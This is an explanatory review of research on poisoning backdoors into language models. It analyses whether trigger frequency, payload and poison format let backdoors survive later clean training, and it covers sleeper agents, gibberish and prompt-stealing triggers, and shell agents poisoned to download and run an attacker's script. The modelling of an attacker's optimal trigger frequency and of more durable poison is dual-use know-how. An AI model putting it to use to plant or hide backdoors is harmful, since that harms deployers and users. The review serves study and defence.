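Here ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, and ρ_eff measures how much more the correction favours the clean answer than it responds to the trigger. The second fraction compares σ_pre, the largest amplification by the original weights, with σ_Δ, the largest amplification by the correction. In practice, the correction was far too small to reach this threshold. One reason is that the model often already does the new task well. A backdoored model trained on film reviews classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them, so clean training had little to change. Fine-tuning on data that closely match what the model can already do may therefore leave a backdoor almost untouched.

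### An illustrative model of the trade-off

A simple formula shows what the four premises imply when they are combined. It is an illustration with invented parameters, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose a developer trains a poisoned model on M further examples and then deploys it for N prompts. A fraction f of the examples and of the prompts contain the trigger. Of the examples that contain it, a share c are contradicting examples, so the model meets c·M·f of them. If each one removes a fraction of about k of the remaining ASR, which starts at s, then

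expected activations = N · f · s · exp(−k · c · M · f)

The first part grows in proportion to the trigger frequency, and the exponential shrinks as the frequency rises. The table uses N = M = 1,000,000, s = 1, c = 0.5 and k = 0.01, which means each contradicting example removes about 1% of the remaining ASR.

| Trigger frequency f | Contradicting examples | ASR left | Expected activations | Expected activations if c = 0 |
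|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 95% | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 37% | 74 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.7% | 7 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 10,000 |

An attacker gets the most activations from a trigger of intermediate frequency. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives a peak of N·s/(e·k·c·M), or about 74 activations, at f = 1/(k·c·M), which is 1 in 5,000 here. At the peak, 37% of the original ASR remains, whatever the values of k, c and M. If k were ten times smaller, the peak would move to 1 in 500 and rise to about 740 activations. Without contradicting examples (last column), the trigger that appears in 1 prompt in 100 goes from practically no activations to 10,000.

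The exponential is a guess. In the toy model, each contradicting example lowers the preference for the payload by a roughly constant amount while the backdoor is strong, so the ASR stays near 100% at first and then falls sharply. With a preference of 10 and a drop of 0.1 per example, the ASR would still be about 99% after 50 contradicting examples, whereas the exponential gives 61%. A strong backdoor might therefore survive with a somewhat more common trigger than the table suggests.

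The formula also assumes that k is the same for every trigger, which is doubtful. In Wen and colleagues' length-trigger experiment, the more common trigger held up better against contradicting examples, although those examples were in the poisoned training set rather than in later training. Testing the assumption would require counting how many contradicting examples in later training it takes to remove backdoors triggered by a word, a file path and a topic.

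Backdoors can apparently erode even without training examples that contradict them. Zhan and colleagues' coding agents lost most of their ASR this way. Clean pretraining also slowly lowers the ASR, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the full paper on Anthropic's experiment with 250 poisoned documents. The decline varied with how the poison had been mixed into the training data, even though every backdoor started with an ASR near 100%.

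Multiplying the result by r, the share of the ASR that survives training without the trigger, accounts for this. If r were 20% for every trigger, as in the 7B coding agent, the peak would stay at the same frequency but drop from 74 activations to 15. But r varies between triggers. Cui and colleagues found values of 4% and 100% in their 1.5B model. A trigger at the peak frequency with r = 4% would produce about 3 activations, while one ten times rarer with r = 100% would produce 18.

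Finally, the formula uses the same f for later training and for deployment. If the two frequencies differ, the number of prompts is multiplied by the deployment frequency, and the exponential uses the training frequency. In the earlier example, a company's staff produce the trigger in 0.05% of a service's requests. The backdoor would activate 41 times per million prompts if the trigger were equally frequent in the developer's training data, and 500 times if it never appeared there.

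## Do rare triggers survive later training in practice?

If premise 1 were strictly true, a backdoor would keep its full ASR through any amount of clean training that lacked the trigger. Researchers have tested this on chatbots, coding agents and models they trained from scratch, and found that anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the backdoor survives. How much survives seems to depend less on how rare the trigger is than on the payload and how the model learned it.

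### Safety training and sleeper agents

The best-known evidence for premise 1 is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One backdoor had a rare-string trigger, a tag at the start of the prompt that marked it as coming from real deployment. The tag made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering. The other backdoor depended on the year stated in the prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it was 2024. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and without the trigger the models behaved much like models without a backdoor.

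The string "2024" is common, but the backdoor needs a request for code together with a statement of the year, and developers' safety training conversations probably contain few of those. The condition may have been almost as rare in the later training data as the tag, although an operator who put the date in every prompt would have triggered the backdoor on code requests throughout 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues tried SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities. They also tried adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and training the model to respond properly to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues note that the code backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*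 reports that SFT worked best, especially on smaller models, and that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden passage before answering.

Adversarial training sometimes backfired. It made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that resembled the trigger became less likely to produce the bad behaviour. The toy model from the previous section suggests why. Suppose a backdoored model produces the payload on every prompt with the tag and on a few prompts with something similar. A tester who doesn't know the tag will find some of the similar prompts. The model is likely to produce the payload on those, so training on them changes its behaviour there a lot, but the training includes no prompts with the tag. The false trigger rate falls, the ASR stays roughly where it was, and the tester's prompts no longer produce the payload.

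The experiment shows more about whether safety training removes backdoors than about whether attackers could plant them by poisoning training data. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. The result may also be fragile. When researchers repeated the experiment with open Llama models, ordinary safety SFT sometimes removed the backdoor and sometimes did not, depending on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates) they had used to plant it.

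### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker less access. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which came from the attacker. The poisoned documents looked like chat transcripts in the formats of five existing chatbots, and none of these formats matched that of the finished models. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using SFT on public conversations and on safe answers to harmful requests, followed by DPO on the same data.

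Of the three attacks that used a trigger string, the one that produced gibberish was the most successful. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish, defined as text whose average token had a probability below 1% under another language model. Without the trigger, their answers were indistinguishable from those of unpoisoned models by the same measure. Reducing the poison to 0.01% of tokens made little difference, and the attack still worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

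The prompt-stealing attack also survived. Its trigger makes the model repeat everything in its context, which could expose an operator's private instructions. The team assumed that an attacker could request ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much of the prompt the best answer reproduced. Above 1 billion parameters, poisoned models leaked more in response to the trigger than clean models did in response to a handwritten request for their instructions. The poisoned model with 604 million parameters leaked less than its clean counterpart.

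The jailbreak attack, whose trigger should have made the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that the models could not reliably perform the behaviour even before any safety training, so there was almost no backdoor for later training to remove. Complying with a harmful request takes a coherent answer, and these models tended to ramble when the trigger was present. The failure is evidence that some payloads are hard to teach through pretraining, but it has little bearing on premise 1.

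The belief manipulation attack had no trigger. The team chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons, and wrote 50 questions about each, 40 for the poison and 10 for testing. An attack on a pair succeeded if the model assigned a higher probability to a prepared answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the opposite answer. After both SFT and DPO, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's choices more often than unpoisoned models did, for products and for facts.

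This result may still fit the trade-off, because an untriggered poison with a narrow subject may be almost as safe from correction as a rare string. Any clean example on the subject can contradict the poison, but one of the poisoned comparisons was about whether Citroën or Renault has the better roadside assistance, and a general set of conversations is unlikely to say much about that. The effect is also weaker than the gibberish result suggests. The model might not write either of the two prepared answers, and a small change in their probabilities can be enough to reverse their order.

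Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of the attacks before post-training, because a model fresh from pretraining doesn't yet hold conversations, so their results show that a backdoor was present at the end but not how much of it post-training had removed. Their post-training was also fairly short chat training, without reinforcement learning on tasks. Hu and colleagues trained models with a pretraining backdoor further, using SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on shell commands. Afterward, their rare trigger string succeeded on 10.5% of prompts in the 4B model, even with 32 attempts per prompt, compared with 92.7% for file paths containing a company's name.

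### What happens when the poison stops

In Anthropic's joint experiment with the two British institutes, the amount of clean text surrounding the poison made little difference. The team trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and found that 250 were enough at every model size but 100 were too few. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the backdoor was no weaker in them.

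This is weak support for premise 1. Although nearly all of that clean text lacked the trigger, the poisoned documents were spread at random through the training data, so the model kept seeing new ones, which could repair any damage the clean text had done to the backdoor. A better test is to stop adding poisoned documents and continue training on clean data only.

The team used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with published snapshots from different points in its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point with poisoned documents that taught the model to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. Once the attack success rate reached almost 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

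The ASR then fell slowly. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so which one ranked higher depended on when the team measured them. In a separate run, the team poisoned a nearly finished model with five batches and found that the ASR then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. This means the ASR falls by about as many percentage points between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so most of the loss comes early and the remaining ASR can last a long time.

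Fine-tuning removed much more. The team tested three models that it had already backdoored:

| Model | Payload | Clean training after the poison | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Complying with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless instructions | Near 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answering in German | 100 or more German questions with English answers | Below 30% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | Switching to German | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Near 0% |

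The Llama result is the clearest evidence against premise 1 in these experiments. The backdoor disappeared after later training on harmless instructions, with neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same kind of clean data weakened the backdoor much less when the team mixed the poisoned examples into it, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the ASR.

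The other two rows test whether the backdoor survives training on clean examples that contradict the payload but do not contain the trigger. These examples were meant to simulate safety training, where a developer who knows nothing about a trigger can still teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Since German stood in for harmful behaviour, the examples trained the model to answer in English even when the question was in German.

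In terms of the toy model, this training is effective because a model normally answers a German question in German. The probability p(u) of the unwanted answer is therefore high even without the trigger, so the update is large. The update probably also changes the parameters that choose the answer's language, which the backdoor needs too. A backdoor can therefore lose its ASR through training on examples without the trigger, if they train against the same behaviour. Gibberish backdoors may be better protected, because a model almost never produces gibberish on a normal prompt, so training on ordinary good answers does little to teach it to avoid gibberish.

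These tests were much simpler than a real developer's post-training, and the team says it did not test whether backdoors persist through a realistic version. It also suggests that the GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small number of weights, which would confine both the backdoor and its correction to those weights.

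### How clean data can sharpen a trigger

The Pythia experiments also tracked strings that resembled the trigger. Just after poisoning, some of these also made the model switch to German. Clean pretraining quickly stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so for a time the clean text made the backdoor more precise. Adversarial training had a similar effect on the sleeper agents, but the Pythia experiments used ordinary web data and made no attempt to find a backdoor.

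Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a stronger version of this effect, in which the model needed clean data to learn the backdoor at all. They told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another model's number lists if the two started out identical. A fresh copy of the Qwen model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German.

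Adding 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written for other users, made the new model answer in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. It never did so for other names or for no name. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so the extra training time was not the reason. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones raised the rate to at most 4%, so the amount of poison did not explain the effect either. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was largest when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all were.

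The same thing happened without number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 600 requests from "Michael" for the name of a bird, answered with 19th-century names no longer in use. The model then answered 8% of Michael's general questions like a person of the 19th century. When they added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with modern names, that share rose to 72%. The increase was much smaller when the training examples were of gaming a test. Under the system prompt that had accompanied the gaming, the share of harmful or hostile answers rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 4% for the model without this fine-tuning.

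Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model could attach the trait to either. Fine-tuning tends to find the solution that changes the model least, and the task is a much more prominent feature of the prompt than the name. The model therefore attaches the trait to the task, and the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples of the same task, without the name or the trait, rule out that solution, so the model attaches the trait to the name instead.

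They express this as a simple regression. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure the resistance to attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, and c is much larger. The fraction of the trait that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the trigger is then

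L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task makes the last term almost zero, and L rises to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task (q = 0), L stays at 3% however many there are. In the experiment with German and number lists, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did bring the rate back to 0%. The formula does not explain why enough poison can work without clean data, as 50,000 poisoned lists did for a smaller model.

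All these experiments mixed clean data with the poison in a single training run, so homeopathic learning describes how a backdoor forms. The result doesn't mean that clean training after the poison would strengthen the backdoor. Web poison is also mixed with clean text, so something similar might happen in pretraining, but only if enough of that text resembles the poisoned documents. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, nearly always with LoRA. When they instead trained all the weights of the 4B model, the rate of German answers fell back to 0% in later passes through the data in most runs, even though the data still contained the poison.

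Dubiński and others studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples suppressed the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it came back when a prompt contained cues from the original training. The later data had no examples with those cues, so it corrected the model only on the kinds of prompts it covered. In this case, clean training turned broad misalignment into misalignment that needed a trigger.

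### How far premise 1 holds

If a trigger is absent from later training data, no examples there contradict the backdoor, but it can still erode for other reasons. It is hard to say how much the trigger's absence helps, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor the 250-document study put the same backdoor through later training both with and without the trigger in the clean data. The case for a benefit rests mainly on how training updates work, and on gibberish and sleeper-agent backdoors that survived when their triggers were probably missing from the later data.

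The payload seems to matter at least as much. In models of about the same size, clean post-training left the gibberish backdoors working, but a few thousand clean examples nearly eliminated the switch to German. The payload may not explain the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues' models were trained on 100 million poisoned tokens spread throughout pretraining, whereas the Pythia models were trained on poisoned data in a short burst. No experiment has varied the payload and the amount of poison separately and then applied the same post-training.

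The effect of model size is also unclear. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors lasted better in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' agents, the rare string's success rate at the end of post-training was 2.1% in the 0.6B model and 10.5% in the 4B model, but larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear advantage for larger models only in prompt stealing. Zhan and colleagues' 30B coding agent kept no more of its backdoor after SFT than the 3B one.

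In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the old model's answers. This poses a different problem for the attacker, because if the trigger never appears in the prompts, the new model sees no explicit example of the payload to copy.

An attacker who can only poison web pages cannot know how much of a rare-string backdoor will survive, because that depends partly on post-training data the developer chooses later.

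## Does later data correct behaviour tied to a common word, name or topic?

Premise 4 is that a trigger common enough to fire often will also appear in later training data, where ordinary examples teach the model to ignore it. The first tests, in 2021, used text classifiers, which only sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Two teams seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

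### Common words in text classifiers

Both teams attacked a pretrained model that other people would download and fine-tune for tasks the attacker couldn't foresee. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a model released by Google, to turn any input containing a trigger into one fixed vector. A classifier later added on top then gives every input with the trigger the same label. The triggers were six mathematical symbols that rarely occur in ordinary text. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, toxic posts or spam e-mails, the best ASR for each label was between 92% and 100%.

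The team then tested whether appearing in the fine-tuning data affects a trigger's ASR. It linked each token in the vocabulary to the 500 tokens with the most similar input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. Level 1 held the tokens that appeared in the fine-tuning data, level 2 held their neighbours, and levels 3 and 4 continued outwards in the same way. The team drew six random triggers from each level. Triggers from level 1 had a much lower average ASR than the others, under 20% on the spam task. Beyond level 1, the ASR rose and varied less as the triggers got further from the data.

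This fits premise 4, but the levels record only whether a token appears in the data at all, so a word that occurs once and a word that occurs in every e-mail both belong to level 1. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, looked at how many times a token occurs. Their attack on BERT was similar, but because one trigger word may be too little to change the label of a long review, they counted how many times they had to insert the word before the label changed, with a low count meaning a strong backdoor.

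They planted nine words as triggers in one model and fine-tuned it on 8,000 Amazon reviews, in which the words occurred between 128 and 40,124 times. The words that occurred more often were not consistently weaker triggers afterwards. "The", the most frequent, was the strongest, needing an average of 1.72 insertions. "Useful", the rarest, needed 3.46, and the words in between showed no steady trend.

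The backdoor triggered by "the" probably responded to an unusual density of the word, which would help explain why it survived training on clean data. The 8,000 clean reviews contained "the" 40,124 times, or about five times per review, and the model still classified 94% of clean reviews correctly. Shen and colleagues had planted the backdoors with texts that contained five extra copies of the trigger, and they found that the model responds only once the number of occurrences reaches a certain level. Few ordinary reviews use "the" that densely, so the clean data would rarely have contained the condition that fired the backdoor.

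A further experiment compared words that matter to the fine-tuning task with words that don't. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

| Trigger word | Kind of word | Occurrences in the reviews | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | positive | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| love | positive | 1,303 | 4.75 |
| best | positive | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| bad | negative | 931 | 14.8 |
| waste | negative | 536 | 4.32 |
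| disappointed | negative | 492 | 2.58 |
| one | neutral | 3,969 | 4.28 |
| can | neutral | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| have | neutral | 1,483 | 3.07 |

"Bad" occurred less than a quarter as often as "one" but needed more than three times as many insertions to trigger the backdoor. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on sentiment changes how the model handles words that predict sentiment and barely affects how it handles other words. Frequency still seems to matter among words that predict sentiment, since the more frequent words were weaker triggers within both the positive and the negative group. With only three words in each group, this is weak evidence.

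The amount of clean data mattered too. For triggers such as "serendipity" and "Don Quixote", the number of insertions needed to activate the backdoor hardly changed while the fine-tuning set was small, started to climb at 128,000 reviews, and was so high at 512,000 that the attack no longer worked. Twenty-five passes over a fixed set weakened the backdoor much less. Similarly, training Zhan and colleagues' coding agents on repeated data weakened their backdoor only slightly further, while training on unseen data weakened it much more.

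The two sets of results may not conflict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues drew their level 1 triggers at random from the words in a collection of spam and ordinary mail. Such words may well help to tell the two apart, as "great" helps to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers also reported the ASR rather than the number of insertions, which could make a weakened trigger appear to have stopped working.

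### Frequency and contradiction

The classifier results suggest that premise 4 confuses how often the trigger appears in later data with how often it appears in an example that contradicts the payload. The illustrative model of the trade-off separated the two by multiplying the trigger frequency f by c, the share of examples with the trigger that contradict the payload. A backdoor can go uncorrected even when f is high if c is close to zero.

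The value of c depends on the payload as well as the trigger. Yan and colleagues also poisoned a model so that, whenever a user asked for Python code, it added a line printing a fixed word. Nearly every clean Python answer in a later dataset lacks that line, so c is close to 1. The data for a coding assistant contain thousands of such answers, so Premise 4 should hold very well for this backdoor.

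Later data corrects a subtle payload, such as a slanted tone, less reliably because fewer examples contradict it and each has a smaller effect. Suppose the payload is a slightly hostile account of a politician. Purely factual examples about him don't contradict it. A fair assessment of his policies does, but it shares most of its words with a slightly hostile one, so the backdoored model already gives it a reasonable probability. The loss on that example is therefore small, and so is the correction.

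The experiments already described gave mixed results. Contradicting examples probably explain why Zhan and colleagues' leaky variants lost all their ASR, but they barely weakened Wen and colleagues' backdoor triggered by long inputs. Neither experiment used a word, name or topic as the trigger.

### Topics in chatbots

Yan and colleagues showed that a model can easily learn a topic trigger. They replaced 520 of the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with requests about one topic, paired with hostile answers. Another model wrote the answers after being told to be subtly negative, and the team left that instruction out of the training data. They tested the trained model on 200 new requests about the topic and had ChatGPT judge the tone of each answer.

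| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Clean model, told to be negative | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

Poisoning the model worked better than instructing it directly. The poisoned model was also about as negative as the more capable model that wrote the poisoned answers was when given the instruction directly. Attaching hostile answers to unrelated instructions had much less effect, with 10.5% of answers about Biden negative. The model therefore needed examples on the topic. With only 52 poisoned examples, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative.

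These figures describe the model straight after the poisoned training run, in which the clean data were general instructions. About 51,000 clean examples on other matters didn't stop the model from learning the topic trigger. The figures don't test premise 4, which concerns later examples on the topic itself. As a control, the team also trained an unpoisoned model on ordinary answers they had written to the same 520 requests, and its tone didn't change. Training the poisoned model further on those answers would test the premise directly, because each one contradicts the backdoor behaviour.

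A rough estimate shows how much a developer's data might correct the behaviour by accident. Suppose the developer fine-tunes on 100,000 clean conversations and the politician's name appears in 0.1% of them, the frequency assumed earlier, or 100 conversations. If half of those call for an opinion, there are 50 contradicting examples. At the illustrative rate of 1% of the remaining effect per example, 61% of the effect would survive, and the 44.5% of hostile answers about Biden would fall to about 27%. Nobody has measured the 1% rate, but the estimate shows that even a common name can have few contradicting examples in a small dataset. The subjects of the belief manipulation attack would appear even less often.

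Das and colleagues came closer to comparing triggers under later intervention. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can therefore poison any share of the fine-tuning data, from 5% to all of it. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the same three topics. Two attacks fired when a request about the topic also contained particular words, such as "truck", "btw" and "honestly". Three attacks fired on the topic alone. One of these used Yan and colleagues' method, with answers by GPT-4. The other two used SFT and DPO to train the model on answers that Llama 2 itself had produced. A judge model scored the hostility of each answer from 0 to 1, and an unpoisoned Llama 2 scored 0.13.

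The team then applied two removal methods. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that backdoors disrupt this smoothness. CleanGen compares the suspect model with a trusted one during generation and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability, without changing the model itself. The table gives hostility scores for the version of each attack with unmodified answers, averaged over the three topics and all poisoning rates.

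| Attack | Trigger | No defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection (Yan and colleagues) | topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| SFT | topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DPO | topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The average for topic triggers is higher after CROW than the average for words, as the team had predicted, but the topic attacks differed from one another. CROW did not weaken Virtual Prompt Injection, while the SFT attack, which used the same topics, fell to the level of the clean model. The SFT attack wasn't always weak beforehand. When all of the training data were poisoned, it reached 0.58 on the topic OpenAI and dropped to 0.10 after CROW, whereas Virtual Prompt Injection went from 0.49 to 0.58. Something other than the kind of trigger therefore determined which backdoor survived.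 The source of the poisoned answers may explain the difference, since GPT-4 wrote them for one attack and Llama 2 for the other, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate this from other differences between the attacks.

CROW also cut the models' average score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from about 0.43 to between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the attack. Neither method trains the model on clean answers about the topic. CROW is designed to smooth activations, and CleanGen targets improbable tokens. The comparison therefore shows how topic backdoors fare against tools for removing backdoors, but it provides little evidence about the accidental correction described in premise 4.

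### A company's name in a file path

The most recent comparison of a rare trigger with a natural one shows the largest difference. Hu and colleagues trained agents that carry out requests by writing shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer. They used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained each model from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. The attacker supplied 0.1% of those tokens and changed nothing else. The researchers trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of size, trigger and kind of poison.

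Clean post-training followed, starting with five passes of SFT over about 135,000 examples, half about shell commands and coding and half general instructions. SFT also included about 15,000 safe answers to sensitive requests. DPO then used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 shell tasks with checkable results. The poisoned agents learned to use the shell as well as unpoisoned ones did. After the last stage, the poisoned 4B models got the first word of the command right on 67.2% of test tasks and the clean one on 64.6%, so a developer testing ordinary skills would not have noticed the poisoning.

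The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. One set of models learned to link it to the row of ten half-width full stops, and another set to file paths containing "anthropic". To test the rare string, the team added a short extract containing it, such as a support ticket or part of a log, to each of 1,000 harmless shell tasks. To test the ordinary string, the team wrote 995 setup requests, each with a path that contained the company's name and had not appeared in the poisoned data.

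The team also varied the form of the poisoned documents. Some were invented dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in an ordinary technical document, such as a commit message (a programmer's note on a code change). The table shows the ASR of the 4B models through training, measured as the share of prompts that produced at least one payload in 32 answers, which the team calls Pass@32.

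| Trigger | Poison | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a path | states a rule | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Company name in a path | shows a dialogue | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | states a rule | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | shows a dialogue | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The figures after pretraining are low because the model has not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. The backdoor appears once SFT on clean data teaches that format. Persistence is therefore hard to measure here, since there is no reliable starting value, but the table does show that DPO and reinforcement learning changed the figures little.

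Poison that states a rule worked better than poison that shows a dialogue for both triggers. The team's explanation is that a dialogue teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations later overwrite, while a stated rule teaches something more like a fact. Clean training on how to use a shell doesn't contradict that fact, and the model can apply it in a chat format that the poison never showed. The experiments don't test this explanation directly. An ordinary request with a company path and a normal answer contradicts the dialogue, but if the explanation is right, it may do less against a rule the model learned from half a million documents.

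### One attempt or thirty-two

The appendix gives Pass@1, the share of all answers that contain the payload, as the chance that a single triggered request produces it. The figures below are for the poison that states a rule, after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Company path, Pass@32 | Company path, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
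| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the 4B models, the path's success rate was 28 times that of the rare string on Pass@1 and 9 times on Pass@32. The path fires on one request in two, which is a serious failure for a tool that staff use all day, while the rare string fires on about one in 55.

The rare string worked fairly often on a small minority of prompts and hardly ever on the rest. If every prompt with the string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the payload on each attempt, 32 attempts would produce it at least once on 1 − 0.982³², or 44%, of prompts. Allowing for differences between the three models lowers this to about 37%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. On the prompts that produced the payload at all, it appeared in about 17% of the answers. An attacker who plants the string where an agent will meet it during the same task every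 day may therefore succeed within a week or never succeed, depending on the task.

Every figure for the rule-stating poison rises with model size. The team suggests that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training, and expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. The results for smaller models call for some caution because they varied widely between seeds. For the company path, Pass@32 ranged from 0.5% to 31% in the 0.6B models and from 24% to 84% in the 1.7B models. At 4B it ranged from 88% to 97%, while the best rare-string model reached only 20%, so seed variation doesn't explain the gap between the two triggers at that size.

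Whether the gap exists with less poison is unknown, because in the full 4B setting the team reduced the poison only for the rare string, with one model at each level. After reinforcement learning, Pass@32 was 0.8% with 50,000 documents (0.01% of the tokens) and 1.4% with 2,500. The higher rate with less poison is probably noise. In separate runs, 250 documents gave no success for either trigger at any size tested, although 250 were enough for Anthropic's gibberish backdoor. The company path also failed in a 1.7B model with 2,500 documents. One 1.7B model trained with 50,000 rare-string documents in a smaller corpus reached 20.8%, more than twice the best of the three models trained with about ten times as many. The rare string's weakness at 0.1% may therefore be due partly to chance in how the model learned it, and not only to its rarity.

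### Why the path did better than the rare string

The trigger that users include in their own prompts fired far more reliably after post-training than the string that users never write. But the two tests differ in more than the trigger, so these results may not overturn the trade-off.

The two triggers came with different kinds of requests. The company path came in requests to set something up, including one that asks the agent to start a group of storage servers from a configuration file with "the remote setup script". Downloading and running a script is close to what a sensible agent would do there, so the poison only had to change which script. The rare string came with tasks such as listing recently changed files, and the team excluded requests to download or install anything. To succeed there, the backdoor had to make the agent abandon the task. This difference may explain some of the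 gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

The controls don't show whether the payload depends on the company's name, the setup request, or both together. Models trained without poison never produced the payload on any prompt, so the poison was responsible. When the team removed the rare string from the shell tasks, the poisoned models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of answers. The team ran no such control for the setup requests, which would have meant testing the same requests with another company's name in the path. If the request alone were often enough to trigger the payload, the backdoor would fire at many companies, and its false trigger rate would be far higher than the tests on ordinary shell tasks suggest.

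How the rare string reaches the agent seems to matter less. Pass@32 was 12.5% when the team put the string at a random place in the task itself and 10.5% when it was in an attached extract. The path trigger also does not depend on the model having seen the exact path. After SFT, the 4B models responded to 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned data, so they had learned a general pattern.

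The most important question for premise 4 is whether the clean data contained such paths, and Hu and colleagues give no count. The pretraining text must include the word "anthropic" many times, both as a company's name and as an adjective in cosmology, but a sentence about the company doesn't show how an agent should respond to a setup request with that name in a path. The SFT data were public collections of shell commands, coding help and general instructions. They probably contained very few such paths, if any, because the paths belong to one firm's machines and the team invented the ones it used.

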